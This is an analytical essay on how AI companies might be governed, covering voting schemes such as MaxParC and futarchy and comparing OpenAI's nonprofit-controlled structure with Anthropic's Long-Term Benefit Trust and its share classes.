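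When a lottery decides the outcome, an option almost everybody dislikes will sometimes win. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. This works because the delegates are imaginary, so the philosopher can stipulate that they never find out. It would not work on a real board, because the members would notice that the lottery wasn't being used.

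Karnofsky worries about repeated votes. If only a losing 30% minority may call a new vote, and nobody changes their mind, its chance of winning at least once in three votes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The majority would then have much less reason to honour the first result. A commenter on his post replied that a separate body or a fixed rule could schedule the votes, just as votes about dinner happen when Kira gets hungry. This works fairly well for identical motions, but less well for a slightly different motion that would recover most of what the minority lost, because somebody has to judge whether it is too similar to the original.

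The commenter also noted that the lottery amounts to drawing one ballot at random and doing what it says. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this in a footnote but think the lottery differs because people bargain first, which might lead them to mark a compromise on their ballots. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino are less optimistic about a random ballot in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (2024), because voters have no incentive to mark a compromise. Suppose seven of ten voters favour option X and three favour Y. Each values their favourite at 100, a compromise, Z, at 90 and the rival option at 0. If all ten vote for Z, everyone gets 90. But a voter who secretly switches back to their favourite has a one-in-ten chance of 100 and a nine-in-ten chance of 90, which averages 91. If everyone does this, Z gets no votes and can't be chosen.

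Heitzig and colleagues fix this with a method called MaxParC, which lets voters make their support conditional. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 5 means the voter approves the option if fewer than 5% of voters don't. If all ten voters give Z a 5, they all approve it and it is certain to win. If one of them withdraws, 10% disapprove, so the other nine approvals lapse and the outcome returns to a lottery with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y. No one therefore gains by withdrawing. If no option has everyone's approval, the method draws one voter's ballot at random and, among the options that voter approves, picks the one the most voters approve.

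In almost three million simulated decisions, MaxParC gave voters 61% satisfaction, on a scale from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite. Plurality voting gave about 67% and a random ballot 57%. Only about 19% of MaxParC decisions had a guaranteed winner, so chance still played a large part.

They also ran an online experiment in 2021 with 616 people, who voted in groups of five on how to divide small sums of money. After eight rounds of plurality voting and eight of MaxParC, participants chose which to use next, and 32% chose MaxParC. Those who were more often in the majority tended to prefer plurality. Computer players filled gaps in about half the rounds, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how people bargain than about which method they like. The result suggests that any such rule could be hard to adopt, since a majority would normally have to vote for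 it.

Heitzig and colleagues recommend these methods for frequent decisions that are not momentous, but Karnofsky is worried about rare, momentous decisions at an AI company.

Karnofsky also listed proportional budgets, under which a coalition with 20% of the votes controls 20% of the spending. Money is easier to share this way than a yes-or-no decision. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in a similar way.

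The moral parliament has another problem, whatever its voting rule. Newberry and Ord admit that it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it considers the options in pairs, and that a full account of it might require solving "the problem of ideal governance". They wrote that a year before Karnofsky's post called for experts to study the same problem.

### Futarchy

Voters may agree on what they want but be wrong about how to get it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy around 2000 to separate these two questions, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". People choose a measure of success by ordinary democratic means. Traders then bet on how each policy would affect that measure, and the policy with the best forecast takes effect.

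The bets use conditional markets. Suppose a company's shareholders care about the share price a year from now and are deciding whether to replace the chief executive. In one market, people trade on next year's price if the chief executive is replaced, and in the other on the price if the chief executive stays. If the first market stands at $110 and the second at $100, the shareholders replace the chief executive. The organisers then cancel all trades in the market whose condition didn't come true and refund the money.

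A conditional price predicts what will accompany a decision, which is not always what the decision will cause. Suppose traders believe that the board will dismiss the chief executive only if an audit uncovers fraud. The first market might then fall to $80, because dismissal would be a sign of fraud, even if a new chief executive would do better in any circumstances. Hanson's main answer is to base the decision directly on the prices, so that nobody with private information makes the choice. That removes much of the problem, but traders still get their money back on any option the company rejects, so they lose nothing if their forecast about it is wrong. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that traders have fully reliable incentives only if every option has some chance of being chosen. A company would therefore sometimes have to choose at random, and would occasionally take an option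 that traders thought was worse.

People with a stake in the decision might also buy heavily on one side to move the price. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory market in 2006 by paying some traders extra for pushing prices up. The other traders expected this and traded against them, and prices stayed about as accurate as before. But correcting prices this way requires other traders with enough money and information, which a market with only a handful of traders may not have.

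Most real trials of futarchy have been run by cryptocurrency projects. MetaDAO, an online organisation, has used it for binding decisions since late 2023. A proposal passes if the organisation's token trades sufficiently higher in the market that assumes approval than in the one that assumes rejection. In spring 2025 Optimism, a blockchain network, ran a more informative test. Several hundred people used play money to forecast how much grants of five or six figures would increase each project's deposits, and the five projects with the highest forecasts won grants. The network's usual committee also picked five, for comparison. After about three months, the forecasts proved several times too high.

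Play money is probably part of the reason, since forecasters lost no real money by being reckless. The measure was also poor, because the dollar value of cryptocurrency deposits rises and falls whether or not anyone receives a grant. Still, choosing a measure is half of what people must do under futarchy, and a network full of people who like markets found it hard.

### What a small company could use

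Conditional approval and proportional chances work with as few as five people, so a small company could try them on office matters or minor spending. It could also use quadratic voting to rank projects. Where everyone knows each other, fake accounts are no threat, but voters can easily make deals. Large online votes are more exposed to fake accounts and less to deals. With either method, the company would want ordinary voting as a fallback for decisions too serious to gamble or trade on.

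Sortition needs a large population to draw from. Choosing three of ten employees by lot spreads the work but doesn't represent the staff very well. A small company could instead pay for a panel drawn from the general public, as the Swiss organisers did, which would suit Karnofsky's concern for people outside the company better than any vote among insiders. His proposal to rewrite a constitution every few years, with a ballot between the ten drafts that collect the most signatures, also assumes enough members to write ten drafts. AI companies choose their directors by more conventional methods.

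Futarchy needs many informed traders, or someone willing to subsidise a few, and an outcome that people can measure soon enough to settle the bets. A private company's best-informed traders would be its own staff, who could also influence the outcome. Futarchy is least suited to the risk that makes AI companies unusual, which is that a product could cause human extinction. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that this would happen, so traders have no financial reason to let the possibility affect the price.

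## How OpenAI and Anthropic divided control

OpenAI and Anthropic both use boards, shares and rights of appointment, rather than drawing directors by lot or letting markets choose their policies, but they have divided control quite differently. The differences show most clearly in the case Karnofsky raised in his 2023 advice to AI companies, where a company has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars but looks too dangerous to release. Somebody must be able to order the company to withhold the model, and the order must stand even if everyone who would lose money by it objects.

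### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control of it. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a seat on the board. A majority of the nonprofit's six directors could therefore hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could outvote them.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the next few days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within five days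 Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board.

This is a very clear example of Karnofsky's caveat that informal influence can matter more than the rules. The directors had the legal power to do what they did, but the company was worth little without its staff, who could get jobs elsewhere.

Employees' reaction to Sam Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence of how they would react to a safety decision. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. Employees would also find it easier to accept holding back one model than losing a chief executive they wanted to keep, and a board that could point to a specific danger might persuade more of them to stay. But holding back the model would still threaten the value of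 their shares.

### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed becoming a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation.

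The Foundation's stake in the business was about one-quarter according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and 26% according to OpenAI. The Foundation controls the corporation through a right to appoint and remove its directors, rather than through that stake. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general to preserve this right (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, can stop the release of a model. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He also attends the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors get on safety and security.

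Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the corporation's own directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Anthropic's directors must balance the two. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes the duty on OpenAI's directors and points out that it covers everything the committee's members do and decide. So an OpenAI director could not properly vote to release a dangerous model just because it would be profitable. The director could still argue that the mission needs a company that stays ahead of less careful rivals, and I expect most real disagreements would take that form.

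The committee's members answer to the rest of the nonprofit's board, which fills its own seats. At first, Kolter was the only member of that board who did not also sit on the corporation's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. Even then, the Foundation's power to remove the corporation's directors is largely held by those same directors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board in 2026. He brings expertise on the danger in question, but one director can do little without the others.

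Changing the rules is harder. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, and the California terms protect the Foundation, as its holder, against charter amendments that would harm it more than other stockholders. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto a change, but an attorney general can take a charity to court.

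Karnofsky had found that a nonprofit's board answers to no one. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware now partly fill that gap by overseeing the board. Both are elected, so voters in those two states have a little more say in the company than people elsewhere, although its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The best reply is that the attorneys general have since put the committee's powers in writing and can check whether OpenAI respects them. The directors had no such backing in 2023, when the staff and Microsoft turned against them.

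### How Anthropic's trust gained its seats

Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who come from outside the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust received a new class of stock in 2023, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to grow over time and as the company raised money, and to reach a majority within four years in any case. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so control again rests with a few people, who here act through a second board.

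John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explained its legal form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect them. Here the designers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but not to members of the public, whose long-term benefit is the trust's purpose.

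The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the fourth of seven seats. The majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps, an earlier appointee, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the company's charter. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties.

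If the trust's three directors had wanted to hold back a model that summer, the other three could have released it. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling its own vacancy, so the weakness was how the trustees used their power, not the charter.

The trustees cannot halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's share filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They reportedly see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company proceeds with its release. If they disagree with the decision, they can advise the directors or replace them. OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases, but Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the people they are supposed to check.

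### The five classes of shares

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and set out a more complicated division of power. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment a week later left the governance structure unchanged. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed and that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all.

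| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
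| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Stockholders decide most matters by general vote, including who fills the seats that the trust does not. The single Class F share determines the outcome of these votes, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could keep this power after giving away 98% of their shares.

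When all seven founders take part, four who agree can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, the votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal that 60% of the Class A votes supported would then pass, so the public's votes count when the founders are divided. The Class F share disappears after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, so when three remain, two of them could still outvote every other stockholder. The Class T share has no expiry date.

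KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Hostile investors would then need more than one election to replace the directors. For now, the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules. The company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee that nominates directors, though the trust may have the final say on its own seats.

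Most of these arrangements are old. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figure that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The family that controls the New York Times has long elected most of its directors through special shares. Purpose trusts and staggered boards are also established in company and trust law. Anthropic's main novelty is to give a majority of the board to people with no family claim or financial stake. OpenAI's main novelty is the duty to disregard stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety, which relies on an existing section of Delaware law that lets a charter limit what a board may do.

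### Who can end the trust

The designers intended the trust's power to be limited. They described the trust as a "modest experiment" in their Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, and they let a supermajority of stockholders change it. The required supermajority would rise over time, since the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

Zach Stein-Perlman drew attention to stockholders' power to override the trustees in 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how many stockholders an override would take, or whether a few large investors could do it together. If they could, the trustees might avoid decisions that would provoke those investors, such as holding back a model at great cost.

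One reply is that the trust has real power until investors take it away. Investors would have to organise and vote to remove the trustees, and doing so over a safety dispute would attract attention. The charter also gave the trust more protection than Stein-Perlman first thought. His follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's rights before then. Two years later, loops reached much the same conclusion and inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

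The 2026 filing appears to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, this is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote. OpenAI's employees overcame their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal vote, though only alongside the founders. The employees may well care more about safety than outside investors do, and some joined for that reason, but many also own stock that would lose value if the company held back its best model.

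Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could probably recognise a badly run company, but they would depend heavily on advice, much of it from Anthropic's staff, to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous.

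### Whether investors should have a way out

Jesse Fried and a co-author, Reiter, examined the same structures from the investors' side in 2026. They saw a conflict in any company that needs investors' money but gives control to a body with a different aim. According to Fortune (2026), they considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. That power limits what investors can lose if the trustees prove foolish or stubborn, which should make them more willing to invest.

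One objection is that investors would most want to use their power over the trust when the trust was doing its job. Holding back a profitable model would look much the same on a balance sheet whether the reasons were good or bad. A high threshold helps because a few impatient funds can't reach it alone, but it applies equally in both cases.

The public offering has also weakened the case for Fried and Reiter's preference. If Mowshowitz is right, buyers of Class A shares cannot end the trust without the founders, yet they still paid about $93.5 billion. They may have reasoned that the founders, with about 240 million Class A shares each, would step in before the trust seriously damaged the share price. That would be more reassuring for investors than for anyone relying on the trust.

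*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, raised the opposite worry. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how the pursuit of profit can gradually push out a company's social aims. The note argued that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic might not prevent this, because the people who provide money and talent have power regardless of the charter.

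Anthropic's finances could create such pressure without anyone casting a vote. Rijo reports that the company has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) also reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A board that held back a major model would have to consider whether the company could still pay for its computing.

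The strongest evidence that drift is not inevitable is OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit control it had planned to give up. But it took pressure from outside officials with legal powers. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has the same power over its structure. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its duties, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that threshold is about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

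Even then, a suit would be hard to win. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure public benefit. That leeway would protect a board equally whether it held back a dangerous model or released it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom instead proposed that ordinary companies develop artificial general intelligence under government rules, with shares open to investors around the world. He did not think this was the fairest arrangement imaginable. Its advantages were that company law already exists, people have some practice relying on it, and foreigners who own part of a project have less reason to fear or sabotage it.

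Anthropic's Class A shares provide the financial half of Bostrom's proposal, since people in many countries can buy them and share in the profits, but they give buyers almost no control. Bostrom's critics could fairly reply that ordinary voting shares would not help much with a dangerous AI model either, because people with no savings would have no vote and those with the most votes would gain the most from releasing it. Bostrom's proposal therefore depends on governments to order a halt, whereas Karnofsky wanted a company's own structure to be able to order one.
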